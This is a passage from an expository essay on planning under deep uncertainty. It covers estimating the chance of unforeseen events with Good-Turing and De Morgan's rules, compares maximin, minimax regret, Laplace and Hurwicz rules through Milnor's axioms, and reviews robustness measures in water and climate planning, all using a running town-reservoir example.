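Her own explanation is that you had an attitude to the missing possibility all along. Learning of another tenant would hardly surprise you in communal lodgings you were visiting for the first time, but it would astonish you in a small flat you had known for years. This is plausible for tenants and coins. But she leaves aside radically new concepts, and the hardest surprises for a planner involve these, such as the synthetic compounds that a town engineer in 1900 could not have imagined.

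Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead thinks we need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before we can say how probabilities should extend to the new set. Schipper (2025) shows in a preliminary note that a person with a tiny doubt about her original probabilities may appear to break the rule. She holds several candidate sets of probabilities, revises each by reverse Bayesianism, and then adopts the one that seems most credible, which may not be the one she started with. These proposals explain why the ratios sometimes change, but a planner still needs to judge what a particular discovery implies about the old possibilities.

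### Estimating the rate of surprises

A planner who has often been wrong about what could happen has some evidence that she is missing something now. Models of learning can easily omit this evidence. In the basic model of *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent who has repeatedly abandoned her beliefs about causes after a surprise remains certain that the truth is among her current ones. The paper then adds an agent who suspects that her beliefs are incomplete. She can't just move some probability onto the possible causal explanations she is missing, because she doesn't know what they are.

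We can still count how often surprises have happened. Statisticians study this as the species-sampling problem, in which a naturalist who has caught many butterflies wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species she has not yet seen. Alan Turing found an answer while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good forgot the details and had to supply another.

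The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If the waterworks has recorded 1,000 incidents, and 37 types of incident appear exactly once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about 37/1,000, or 3.7%.

To see why, imagine hiding one of the 1,000 reports at random. The hidden incident is of a type absent from the other 999 only if that type appears once in the whole record, and the chance of this is 3.7%. If the next incident is like one picked at random from the record, it has about the same chance of being new. More formally, let each type i have a fixed probability pᵢ, and let n be the number of incidents. The average chance of a new type after n incidents, and the average value of the estimate, are

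$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The two differ by at most 1/n, or a tenth of a percentage point here.

A single record can still mislead. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the estimate to false statements by chatbots, uses a bound on how far the true chance of novelty can stray from its average. With 1,000 observations, the true chance exceeds the average by more than six percentage points at most about 3% of the time, which is a loose guarantee for a figure of 3.7%. If every type had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, which few planners would believe. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that without assumptions about how common the various types are, no method can guarantee that its relative error will shrink to zero as the record grows.

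A related method by Good and Toulmin estimates how many new types a larger sample will contain. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the method works well until the additional observations outnumber the original ones, after which it can become unstable. The waterworks could use it for the next 1,000 incidents but probably not for the next 10,000.

### Beliefs about things without names

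Good and Turing's method estimates a frequency, while Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, considers how a person could have beliefs about types she cannot name. These beliefs are about the pattern of repetition. For example, if she has never thought of a chemical spill, she has no probability that the third incident will be one, but she can have a probability that it will be the same type as the first, or that all three will be different types.

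Zabell's central assumption is that the order of observations carries no information. Any two patterns with the same group sizes are equally probable, so two incidents of one type and one of another have the same probability whether the odd one comes first, second or last. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for novelty in 1838 that fits this assumption. The rule can be described with an urn that starts with one black ball. When you draw the black ball, you have found a new type, and you put it back with a ball of a new colour. When you draw a coloured ball, you put it back with another of the same colour. After n draws the urn holds n + 1 balls, one of them black, so the chance that the next draw gives a new type is 1/(n + 1).

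After 1,000 incidents De Morgan's rule gives about 0.1%, far less than Good-Turing's 3.7%. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a more flexible rule that includes De Morgan's as a special case:

$$P(\text{new type}) = \frac{\alpha k + \theta}{n + \theta}$$

Here k is the number of types seen so far, θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start, and α is how much past novelty raises her expectation of more. De Morgan's rule has α = 0 and θ = 1. If the waterworks has seen 80 types and sets α to 0.45, the chance of a new type is 3.7% instead of 0.1%. Schipper shows how to work out a person's α and θ from the bets she would accept, but not which values she ought to have. Under this rule, the ratios between the probabilities of known types also stay the same when a new one appears, so reverse Bayesianism holds when discoveries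 have no special bearing on what came before.

### When the order matters

When the world is changing, the order of observations matters. Suppose 30 of the 37 types seen only once turned up in the last 100 incidents, after the waterworks installed new control software. At least 30% of recent incidents were then of a new type, but the estimate is still 3.7%. It would also be 3.7% if all 37 had occurred in the first 100 incidents and none since. Hiding a report at random no longer simulates the next incident, because most of the reports date from before the new software.

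Statisticians can relax the assumption to some extent. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (2025) belongs to a line of work on sequences in which each observation may depend on earlier ones, as when a burst main makes a pump failure more likely the next day. These methods still require the process to be stable over the long run. The waterworks could also count only recent records, but it would then have less data and would have to know when the change happened.

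The estimate also depends on how the waterworks sorts its incidents. It will rarely see a new type if it files every broken pipe under "pipe failure", but almost every incident will be new if it records the exact street, depth and cause. The right level of detail depends on which differences matter, as with the columns of the town's table, and a planner may learn that only from an unfamiliar incident.

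### What a surprise would cost

Even when the assumption holds, 3.7% is a total for all unseen outcomes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) stresses that such results do not give the probability of each one. The 3.7% could come from one type of incident or a thousand, and those incidents could be trivial or catastrophic.

The effects of an unforeseen situation may also continue after the first encounter. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) studies software that learns by trial and error how valuable each situation is. When the software meets a situation it had no way to represent, its estimates become less accurate on average, because what it has learned now has to cover a larger set of situations.

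The town's choice can depend heavily on how bad an unlisted kind of year would be. Suppose the council gives such a year a probability of 3.7%. If the year is instead one of the listed kinds, the council expects a normal year with probability 70%, a dry year with 20% and a severe drought with 10%. Over the listed years, the reservoir averages 88 points and desalination 59.1. Desalination is therefore better only if it would beat the reservoir by more than about 752 points in the unlisted year, which is over seven times the highest payoff in the table. A council that expects surprises to be about as bad as a drought can build the reservoir. A council that worries about mass poisoning might put the difference far above 752 points. Neither council can learn from the record of 1,000 incidents how bad the next new type will be.

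## Do worst-case and least-regret rules remove the need for probabilities?

Maximin and minimax regret are two of four well-known rules that use only the table of payoffs. In the formulas below, u(f, s) is the payoff of plan f in situation s, and n is the number of situations.

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced, selects the plan whose worst payoff is highest:

$$\max_f \min_s u(f,s)$$

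Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951 as an improvement, although Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, credit it to Niehans in 1948. A plan's regret in a situation is how far it falls short of the best available plan there, and the rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_f \max_s \left[\max_g u(g,s) - u(f,s)\right]$$

The equal-weights rule goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats all the situations as equally probable and selects the highest average:

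$$\max_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_s u(f,s)$$

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist, proposed a mixture of optimism and pessimism in 1951. The user picks a weight λ between 0 and 1 for each plan's best payoff, and the worst payoff gets the rest:

$$\max_f \left[\lambda \max_s u(f,s) + (1-\lambda)\min_s u(f,s)\right]$$

The four rules give these scores for the town's three plans:

| Plan | Average payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Hurwicz score, λ = 0.5 |
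|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 66.7 | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Desalination | 57.7 | 55 | 40 | 57.5 |
| Mixed | 61.3 | 40 | 22 | 59 |

Equal weights favour the reservoir, maximin favours desalination and minimax regret favours the mixed plan. The reservoir is the best option in a normal or dry year, and the mixed plan's regret is 22 in a normal year and 14 in a dry one. In a severe drought, desalination is best and the mixed plan's regret is 15. Hurwicz's rule favours desalination if λ is below about 0.45, the mixed plan if λ is between about 0.45 and 0.48, and the reservoir if λ is higher.

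Two of these rules use probabilities implicitly. Weighting the three kinds of year equally gives each a probability of one third. Every plan in the table does best in a normal year and worst in a severe drought, so its Hurwicz score is its expected payoff when a normal year has probability λ, a severe drought 1 − λ, and a dry year zero.

Maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities, but we can work out which probabilities would lead a council to make the same choices by maximising expected payoff. Desalination has the highest expected payoff only if the probability of severe drought is at least about 39%. The mixed plan has the highest only if that probability is between about 49% and 55%, and not always even then. A council that maximised expected payoff would therefore rarely build the mixed plan.

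A council that uses maximin can answer that it holds no such belief and only wants a guarantee. Desalination provides one, because its expected payoff is at least 55 whatever the probabilities of the three kinds of year.

### What each rule takes from the list

Suppose a hydrologist points out that a severe drought can begin in spring or autumn, and the council gives each case its own column with the same payoffs. Nothing about the town has changed, but the equal-weights rule now gives severe drought a probability of one half instead of one third. The averages become 55 for the reservoir, 57 for desalination and 56 for the mixed plan, so the rule switches from the reservoir to desalination.

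Splitting a column does not change which plan maximin selects, but adding a new one can. Desalination needs a lot of electricity, and the table has no column for a long power failure. Suppose we add one, with payoffs of 70 for the reservoir, 5 for desalination and 45 for the mixed plan. The worst payoffs become 20, 5 and 40, so maximin now selects the mixed plan. Without that column, it recommended desalination, the plan that does worst in a power failure. Equal weights still favour the reservoir, and minimax regret still favours the mixed plan.

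Minimax regret also depends on which plans are listed. Suppose the original table had a fourth plan, a large groundwater reserve that is poor value in most years but lets the town sell water to its neighbours in a severe drought. Its payoffs are 30, 40 and 90. The best available payoff in a severe drought rises from 55 to 90, which raises every other plan's regret there by 35. The largest regrets are now 70 for the reservoir, 40 for desalination, 50 for the mixed plan and 70 for the groundwater reserve. Adding the reserve changes the rule's choice from the mixed plan to desalination, even though the reserve itself isn't selected.

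Removing a plan can have the same effect. If the council had ruled out desalination at the start, the largest regrets would have been 20 for the reservoir and 22 for the mixed plan. Minimax regret would then have selected the reservoir, even though it had not selected desalination when that plan was available.

### Conditions that no rule can meet together

The mathematician John Milnor looked for general conditions that would separate the rules. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, which he published again as a book chapter in 1954, took an axiomatic approach. His final list has ten conditions, and all four rules meet six of them. For example, each rule ranks the available plans in a consistent order, ignores the labels on plans and situations, and puts one plan above another if it pays more in every situation. The rules differ on the other four:

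| Condition | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a plan does not change the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding the same amount to every plan's payoff in one situation does not change the ranking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Duplicating a situation does not change the ranking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A coin toss between two equally ranked plans is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

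A relief payment illustrates the second condition. Suppose the national government promises the town 40 points in any severe drought, whatever it has built. The payoffs in the severe-drought column become 60, 95 and 80, and the worst payoffs across all years become 60 for the reservoir, 58 for desalination and 66 for the mixed plan. The payment changes the maximin choice from desalination to the mixed plan, even though the town would receive it with either plan. Regrets stay the same because the payment raises every payoff in the column, including the best, by the same amount.

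People disagree about whether the switch is a mistake. Luce and Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, describe a cautious person who treats the less desirable situation as somewhat more likely. A large enough payment can change which situation is less desirable, which gives the person a reason to reconsider. But Luce and Raiffa also think most people who learn of the condition will accept it and revise their choice. The town's council might well side with the cautious person, since relief money makes a drought less frightening.

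No rule can meet all ten conditions. Milnor proved that equal weights is the only rule that satisfies the first two conditions in the table and also orders plans consistently, ignores labels and ranks a plan higher if it pays more in every situation. But it fails the third condition, as the two columns for drought showed. So unless a council gives up one of the more basic conditions, its ranking must depend on other plans, on payments common to every plan, or on how it divides the situations.

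### Why only the best and worst can matter

Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) argued that a choice made in complete ignorance should not depend on how the possibilities are divided into situations. Their essay *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, first published in 1972, set out to describe such ignorance "by not presupposing a fixed list of states of nature". For example, someone completely ignorant about the weather has no reason to count severe drought as one situation rather than two, so her choice should not depend on the count. From this and a few other conditions, they derived that a rule can depend only on each plan's best and worst payoffs.

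*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the idea to notes Hurwicz wrote in 1951, and gives a simplified proof that we can follow with the reservoir. Take two invented plans. Plan A pays 100 in a normal year and 20 in any other, while plan B pays 20 in a normal year and 100 in any other. The plans differ only in which label goes with which payoff, so a completely ignorant council must rank them equally. Now divide "any other year" into dry years and severe droughts:

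| Plan | Normal year | Dry year | Severe drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Reservoir | 100 | 80 | 20 |

A and B each have the same payoff in both new situations, so the division should not change their equal ranking. Plan C has the same payoffs as B in a different order, so it ranks equally with B and therefore with A. The reservoir's payoff is never lower than A's or higher than C's. If a plan is at least as good as another whenever its payoff is at least as high in every situation, the reservoir must rank equally with both. Its ranking would be the same for any dry-year payoff from 20 to 100.

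Insensitivity to division is the main reason that only the best and worst payoffs matter. Plan C pays 100 in two columns and Plan A in only one, but the council could change those numbers by redrawing the columns. The rule therefore cannot depend on how many situations give a certain payoff, and without that information, the payoffs in between cannot affect the ranking.

The result leaves open how to combine the best payoff with the worst. Hurwicz's weighted average is one way, but the coin-toss condition narrows the choice to maximin. Suppose plan D pays 20 in a normal year, 100 in a dry year and 20 in a severe drought, so that it ranks equally with A. A coin toss between A and D gives an expected payoff of 60 in normal and dry years and 20 in a severe drought. By the condition, the coin toss is at least as good as A. It also cannot be better than C, which pays at least as much in every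 type of year and ranks equally with A. The coin toss therefore ranks equally with A, even though its best payoff is 60 rather than 100. Repeating the step brings the best payoff as close to 20 as we like. If the ranking also has no sudden jumps, only the worst payoff matters.

Critics find the result hard to accept when there are many situations. Luce and Raiffa compare a plan that pays 1 in 99 situations out of 100, and nothing in the other, with a plan that pays 1 in a single situation and nothing in the rest. Hurwicz's rule ranks them equally, whatever the weight. The first looks clearly better, but Hurwicz could reply that this impression assumes the truth is more likely to be among the 99, which someone completely ignorant cannot assume. This reply is consistent, but it implies that complete ignorance is very rare, because a town that knows anything about its climate will have some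 reason to think that 99 situations, taken together, are more likely than one.

Minimax regret passes the duplication test even though it doesn't depend only on each plan's best and worst outcomes. This is consistent with Arrow and Hurwicz's result because minimax regret violates another of their conditions. That condition, as stated in *Decision-Making under Ignorance*, requires that if two plans tie for best, adding more plans to the menu must leave both best or neither. Minimax regret can fail this condition because a new plan can raise the largest regret of one tied plan but not the other.

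### Does the argument against equal weights prove too much?

The conditions also make plans A and C equal, although C is never worse than A and yields 80 more in a dry year. A council should surely prefer C. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, turns this conflict into an impossibility theorem. No rule can simultaneously ignore how situations are divided, treat situations symmetrically, rank plans consistently, remain unaffected by added plans, and always prefer a plan that is sometimes better and never worse.

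Binmore rejects equal weights because the resulting ranking depends on how the possibilities are divided. Gustafsson replies that this objection rules out every plausible rival too. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule pass the division test only by treating A and C as equally good, although C is sometimes better than A and never worse. A maximin council could avoid this by first discarding any plan that is sometimes worse than another and never better, but its ranking of A and B would then depend on whether C was available. A and B tie when they are the only plans, but adding C would eliminate A and leave B.

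Another repair, called leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst payoffs, then the third-worst, and so on. It correctly ranks C above A. However, it ranks A and B equally when there are two columns and ranks B higher when there are three, because B then has one payoff of 20 and A has two. Leximin's rankings therefore depend on how situations are counted, as they do with equal weights.

The obvious solution is to find a correct way to divide up the situations. Gustafsson considers treating two situations as distinct whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably produce a vast number of situations, since for almost any split someone could devise an option whose outcome differs between the two sides. The theorem therefore removes the main reason for thinking the alternatives to equal weights less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify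 equal weights.

### How much should the worst case count?

The standard complaint about maximin is that it is too cautious. Luce and Raiffa compare a plan that yields 0 or 100, depending on which of two situations occurs, with one that yields 1 in both. Maximin selects the second, and would still do so if the 1 became 0.00001 and the 100 became a million. This makes sense against an opponent who will pick the situation that hurts most, but the weather is not an opponent, so the argument from games does not apply to the town. Luce and Raiffa still allow that extreme caution may be wise in some circumstances. A town that would have to be abandoned if its payoff fell below 50 has good reason to build the desalination plant.

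Maximin can also fail to distinguish between plans that share the same worst payoff. Suppose the council adds a column for an earthquake that destroys whatever it has built, with a payoff of 0 for every plan. All three worst payoffs are now 0, so maximin ranks the plans equally, even though they still differ in every other year. If the reservoir's payoff after the earthquake were 1, maximin would select it because of that one point. The more disasters a planner lists, the more likely such results become. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst payoffs of 20, 55 and 40, and minimax regret is unaffected by the all-zero column because every plan has zero regret there.

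Even the case for looking at the worst situation rests on an assumption about payoffs. Puppe and Schlag (2006) point out in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* that Milnor's proof assumes any payoff possible in one situation is possible in the others. In the town's table, the drought payoffs run from 20 to 55 and all the others are 58 or more. If no possible plan could close that gap, Milnor's conditions for maximin would also permit a rule that ignored severe drought and compared only each plan's worst payoff in the other two years. Those payoffs are 80, 58 and 66, so the rule would select the reservoir.

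The requirement to ignore labels has little force in that case, because a payoff of 20 could never occur in a normal year, so nobody could swap the two columns. Puppe and Schlag show that maximin is again the only possible rule if the payoff ranges overlap and mixing every plan with the same fixed payoff does not change the ranking. The groundwater reserve would provide such an overlap, since its payoff is 90 in a severe drought and 30 in a normal year. The argument for focusing on the worst case therefore depends partly on which payoffs are possible, including those of plans nobody has proposed.

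Blesch and Eisenhauer measure what is lost by being cautious in a small statistical problem. Someone draws 50 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and then guesses the share of black balls. The payment is 1 minus the squared error. One method reports the share in the sample. The other moves that figure a tenth of the way towards one half, which helps if the true share is near the middle and hurts if it is near 0 or 1.

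When half the balls are black, which is the worst case for both methods, the expected squared error is 0.0050 for the plain method and 0.0041 for the cautious one. Averaged over all possible shares of black balls with equal weight, it is 0.0033 for the plain method and 0.0035 for the cautious one. Maximin and minimax regret both favour the cautious method, while equal weighting favours the plain one. The three rules treat the unknown share differently, but they all still use ordinary probabilities for the draws.

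### Should an option nobody chooses matter?

Minimax regret avoids much of maximin's pessimism, but its choice between two plans can depend on which other plans are available. This troubled the statistician Herman Chernoff, who thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Luce and Raiffa illustrate this with a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has tuberculosis and answers yes. When a nurse reminds him that he may also answer "undecided", he changes his answer to no.

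Sometimes a new option carries information. In another of their stories, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon, then switches to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs, which he dislikes but takes as a sign of a good restaurant. This doesn't justify minimax regret, because the council learns nothing from the groundwater reserve about how likely a drought is.

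Comparing plans only two at a time would stop a third plan from affecting how the other two rank, but the resulting rankings can form a circle. Luce and Raiffa give an example of three plans whose payoffs in three possible situations are (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10). If the plan with the smaller maximum regret wins each comparison, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

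Defenders reply that the dependence is limited and has a purpose. The economist Jörg Stoye gave a set of axioms that single out minimax regret, which Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*, restate. Several are familiar from maximin, including symmetry between situations and a weak preference for hedging. Two others set minimax regret apart:

- Independence: mixing every plan on the menu with the same further plan, in the same proportions, does not change the ranking. Maximin violates this condition.
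- Independence of never strictly optimal alternatives: adding or removing a plan that is not strictly the best in any situation does not change the ranking.

Under the second axiom, adding a plan to the menu can change the ranking of the others only if it raises the best attainable payoff in some scenario. If the groundwater reserve's payoff in a severe drought were 50 instead of 90, it would not affect any other plan's regret. A payoff of 90 means the council could do much better in a drought than the other plans allow. Someone who judges plans by missed opportunities has a reason to care about that, even if she would never build the reserve.

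The axiom also distinguishes minimax regret from a well-known inconsistency in human choice. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 36% of 106 people chose a Cross pen over $6 in cash. When another 115 people were also offered a second, less attractive pen, 46% chose the Cross pen and only 2% chose the new one. Minimax regret cannot produce this effect, because adding a pen that is worse than the Cross pen in every way does not change the regret of choosing the Cross pen or the cash.

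Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and uses menu-dependence to define when a person perceives ambiguity (another name for Knightian uncertainty). On this approach, if adding an irrelevant option changes someone's choice, that is evidence that they perceive ambiguity, not necessarily that they are irrational. The definition helps interpret behaviour, but it will not persuade a critic who thinks that people facing ambiguity should still ignore irrelevant options.

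Requiring a rule to ignore both irrelevant plans and common payments leads back to probability. Luce and Raiffa report a theorem, which does not assume complete ignorance, about rules that always select something, reject any plan that is sometimes worse than another and never better, and allow a coin toss between two optimal plans. If such a rule is also unaffected by payments common to every plan and by added plans that are not themselves optimal, then there is a probability distribution over the situations under which every plan it selects has the highest expected payoff. If the rule ignores the labels on situations too, that distribution must give them all equal probability.

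The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise in 1952 for people who have rough probabilities but don't fully trust them. The council finds the smallest achievable maximum regret, which is 22 in the original table, and sets a higher limit that it could tolerate. It then picks the plan with the highest expected payoff among those within the limit. With the earlier probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a limit of 30 leaves only the mixed plan. Raising the limit to 35 also allows the reservoir, which the council then picks because its expected payoff is 88, against 71.8 for the mixed plan.

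## Does the choice of measure change which plan counts as robust?

The town's payoffs are invented, and we could easily invent others for which all four rules give the same plan. How often the rules give different plans in practice depends on the actual plans and uncertainties. Much of the evidence comes from water engineers and climate economists, who often work with hundreds or thousands of situations, which they call scenarios, futures or states of the world.

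These planners describe their problem as deep uncertainty, which *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) defines as a situation where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how much different outcomes matter, or how outside conditions will change. This is broader than Knightian uncertainty because it includes disagreement. A council can face deep uncertainty even if every member is confident in a probability for drought, as long as those probabilities differ.

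### Simulate, find the failures, revise

In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making, a procedure for such problems. The people involved first decide which plans to consider, how to measure success and which conditions are uncertain. An analyst then runs each plan through a computer model under many combinations of those conditions. For the town, one run might combine 12% less rain, 30% more demand and double the electricity price.

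The next step is scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the results for a simple description that covers most of a plan's failures and few of its successes. It might find that the reservoir usually fails when rainfall drops by more than 15% and demand grows by more than 20%. The planners then revise the plan, for example by reserving a site for a desalination plant and starting construction if the reservoir falls below a set level. They run the revised plan through all the futures again, since it may have new weaknesses, and stop when they can accept the failures that remain.

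The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams in the American West, began exploring such methods in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). Planners can use the procedure to find out when a plan fails, but they still need a measure of robustness to compare plans.

### Three choices inside every measure

McPhail and colleagues break each measure into three steps. The first scores a plan's performance in each situation by its payoff, its regret, or whether the payoff is acceptable. The second selects the situations that count, and the third combines their scores into one number.

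| Measure | Score | Situations that count | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Payoff | Worst | None needed |
| Equal weights | Payoff | All | Average |
| Hurwicz | Payoff | Best and worst | Weighted average |
| Minimax regret | Regret | Worst | None needed |
| Domain criterion | Acceptable or not | All | Share acceptable |
| Undesirable deviations | Shortfall from the plan's own median | Worse half | Sum |

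They suggest matching each step to the decision. If a city must never run out of water, a yes-or-no score makes sense. If paying for infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary is also a concern, regret is more suitable. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight the extreme situations should get.

They then compared ten measures on three cases. In southern Adelaide, Australia, the plans were 72 combinations of desalination plants, rainwater tanks and other sources, tested in 125 climate futures. Each plan was scored by the share of years in which supply met demand. At Lake Como in Italy, the plans were 19 rules for releasing water, tested in 28 climate futures. Farmers downstream want a full lake in summer, while the city of Como wants a low one to prevent floods, so the analysis scored irrigation and flooding separately. The third case was an imaginary river modelled on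 a stretch of the Rhine, with 11 long-term flood plans tested in 3,000 futures.

For every pair of plans, they checked whether two measures put them in the same order. The percentages of pairs on which some of the measures agreed were:

| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Rhine damage | Rhine casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
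| Maximin and equal weights | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Undesirable deviations and minimax regret | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |

Equal weights and minimax regret ranked at least 89% of pairs the same way in every case, even though they choose different plans for the town. Maximin usually agreed with them too, except in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of 0% in their worst future, so maximin ranked them as equal, much as it did when the town's table included an earthquake that destroys everything. A tie under only one of the measures does not count as agreement, so the 41% figure is partly due to these ties.

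The 6% for irrigation is much closer to a complete reversal. McPhail and colleagues attribute it to drier summers affecting the release rules unevenly. The measure also contributes, because it compares a plan only with its own median, so a plan can score well by being steadily poor. Suppose the town had a plan with a payoff of 50 in every kind of year. Desalination has a higher payoff in all three, but its payoff of 55 in a severe drought is 3 below its median, while the constant plan never falls below its own. By this measure the constant plan is more robust, which contradicts the paper's statement that all measures agree when one plan is better in every situation. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five measures on a European energy policy and found it very informative to report the average and the spread separately, which lets planners see this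 kind of trade-off.

Two measures can rank most pairs of plans in the same order and still put different plans first. The 72 Adelaide plans form 2,556 pairs. If two rankings were identical except that the top plan in one was at the bottom of the other, only 71 pairs would be in a different order, and the rankings would still match on 97% of pairs.

Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, studied how the choice of measure affects planning for the water supply of the Research Triangle region in North Carolina. They compared two measures based on regret with two based on acceptable performance. The two regret measures tended to agree, but the full range of methodological choices led to substantially different plans. The researchers recommend searching for good plans instead of fixing a list beforehand, and using the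 model to discover which uncertainties matter most instead of assuming the answer.

### Doing well by several measures at once

A planner who cannot decide between measures might look for a plan that does reasonably well on all of them. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, worked out how well this can succeed for a seller setting a price. She knows only the average and the maximum that buyers would pay, and she may choose her price at random from a distribution she designs.

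The paper considers three goals. The seller can maximise her worst-case revenue, minimise her largest regret, or maximise her worst-case ratio, which is her revenue as a share of what she would have earned if she had known the buyers' valuations. To compare the goals, the paper expresses each result as a percentage of the best that any pricing method could guarantee. For regret, where lower is better, 50% means that the largest regret is twice the smallest achievable. The lowest percentages across a range of average valuations were:

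| Goal the seller optimises | Worst-case revenue | Regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case revenue | 100% | 58% | 75% |
| Regret | 45% | 100% | 44% |
| Ratio | 68% | 93% | 100% |

A method that optimises a single goal guarantees at most 58%, 44% or 68% across all three, depending on which goal it is. A method designed for all three guarantees at least 92% on each. This combined method works less well when the seller knows less. If she knows the median valuation instead of the average, it guarantees 61%, compared with 41% for the best single-goal method.

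We can score the town's plans in the same way. The mixed plan has the smallest maximum regret and the best worst-case ratio. Its lowest score is 73%, for its worst payoff (40, compared with desalination's 55). Desalination's lowest score is 55%, for regret, and the reservoir's is 36%, for its worst payoff. The mixed plan is therefore a good compromise for a council that cannot agree on a rule.

### Regret and carbon emissions

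In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues used minimax regret to study how fast the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions. They built 100 models by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two assumptions about when large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air becomes feasible, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. They calculated the emissions path with the highest expected welfare in each model, then tested every path in all 100 models.

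The minimax regret path, which has the smallest maximum regret, reaches zero emissions in 2050. About 80% of the paths get there later, and 30% only after 2100. Peak warming under the minimax regret path averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C, while the average over all paths is 2.6°C and the highest value is 5°C. A path that maximises average welfare, with all 100 models given equal weight, reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax regret path.

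In these models, paths that exceeded the ideal total by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon had roughly four times the average regret of paths that fell short of it by the same amount, and about fifteen times the maximum regret. The largest regrets occur under one of the five damage estimates, in which warming permanently slows economic growth. The case for cutting emissions quickly therefore depends a good deal on including that estimate.

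Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the smallest average regret, and found that it too reaches zero in 2050. They take this as a sign that the result does not depend much on the form of regret. But the average regret of path x over the 100 models is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_s \left[w^*_s - w(x,s)\right] = \frac{1}{100}\sum_s w^*_s \;-\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_s w(x,s)$$

Here w(x,s) is the welfare that path x yields in model s, and w*ₛ is the highest welfare achievable in that model. The first term on the right is the same for every path, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare with equal weights. The two calculations still gave results nearly thirty years apart, probably because the first was limited to 100 paths, each tailored to a single model, while the second allowed new paths. On the same list of 100 paths, minimax regret and equal weights give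 almost the same course until 2050. Much of the reported contrast may therefore come from the list of candidates, a problem that Herman and colleagues' advice to search for plans is meant to avoid.

The study acknowledges other limits: its paths never adjust as people learn more, and its models cover only a narrow range of views about the cost of cutting emissions. A higher discount rate, which gives less weight to future welfare, slows most paths, but the minimax regret path is still among the stricter ones.

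### Where the futures come from

Robust decision making starts from scenario neutrality. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* describes this as the assumption that the way analysts generate futures does not affect robustness, provided the futures are evenly spread over a wide enough range. What counts as an even spread depends on how the analyst measures each condition, even though spreading futures evenly appears to avoid probabilities.

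Suppose the town scores each plan by the share of futures in which its payoff is acceptable. The reservoir is acceptable if annual rainfall is above 500 millimetres, and desalination is acceptable if electricity costs at most twice today's price. The analyst considers rainfall between 200 and 700 millimetres and prices between one and four times today's. If she spreads the futures evenly over both ranges, the reservoir is acceptable in 40% of them and desalination in 33%. She could just as reasonably spread the prices evenly by doublings, with as many futures between one and two times today's price as between two and four. Desalination is then acceptable in 50% of the futures and scores higher than the reservoir, although the ranges are the same.

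In general, the score of plan f is

$$\int \mathbf{1}\left[u(f,s) \ge c\right] \rho(s)\, ds$$

where c is the lowest acceptable payoff, the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ρ describes how densely the analyst samples each region. Mathematically, ρ is a probability distribution, whatever the analyst calls it, and the score is the probability of acceptable performance. The average payoff depends on ρ in the same way.

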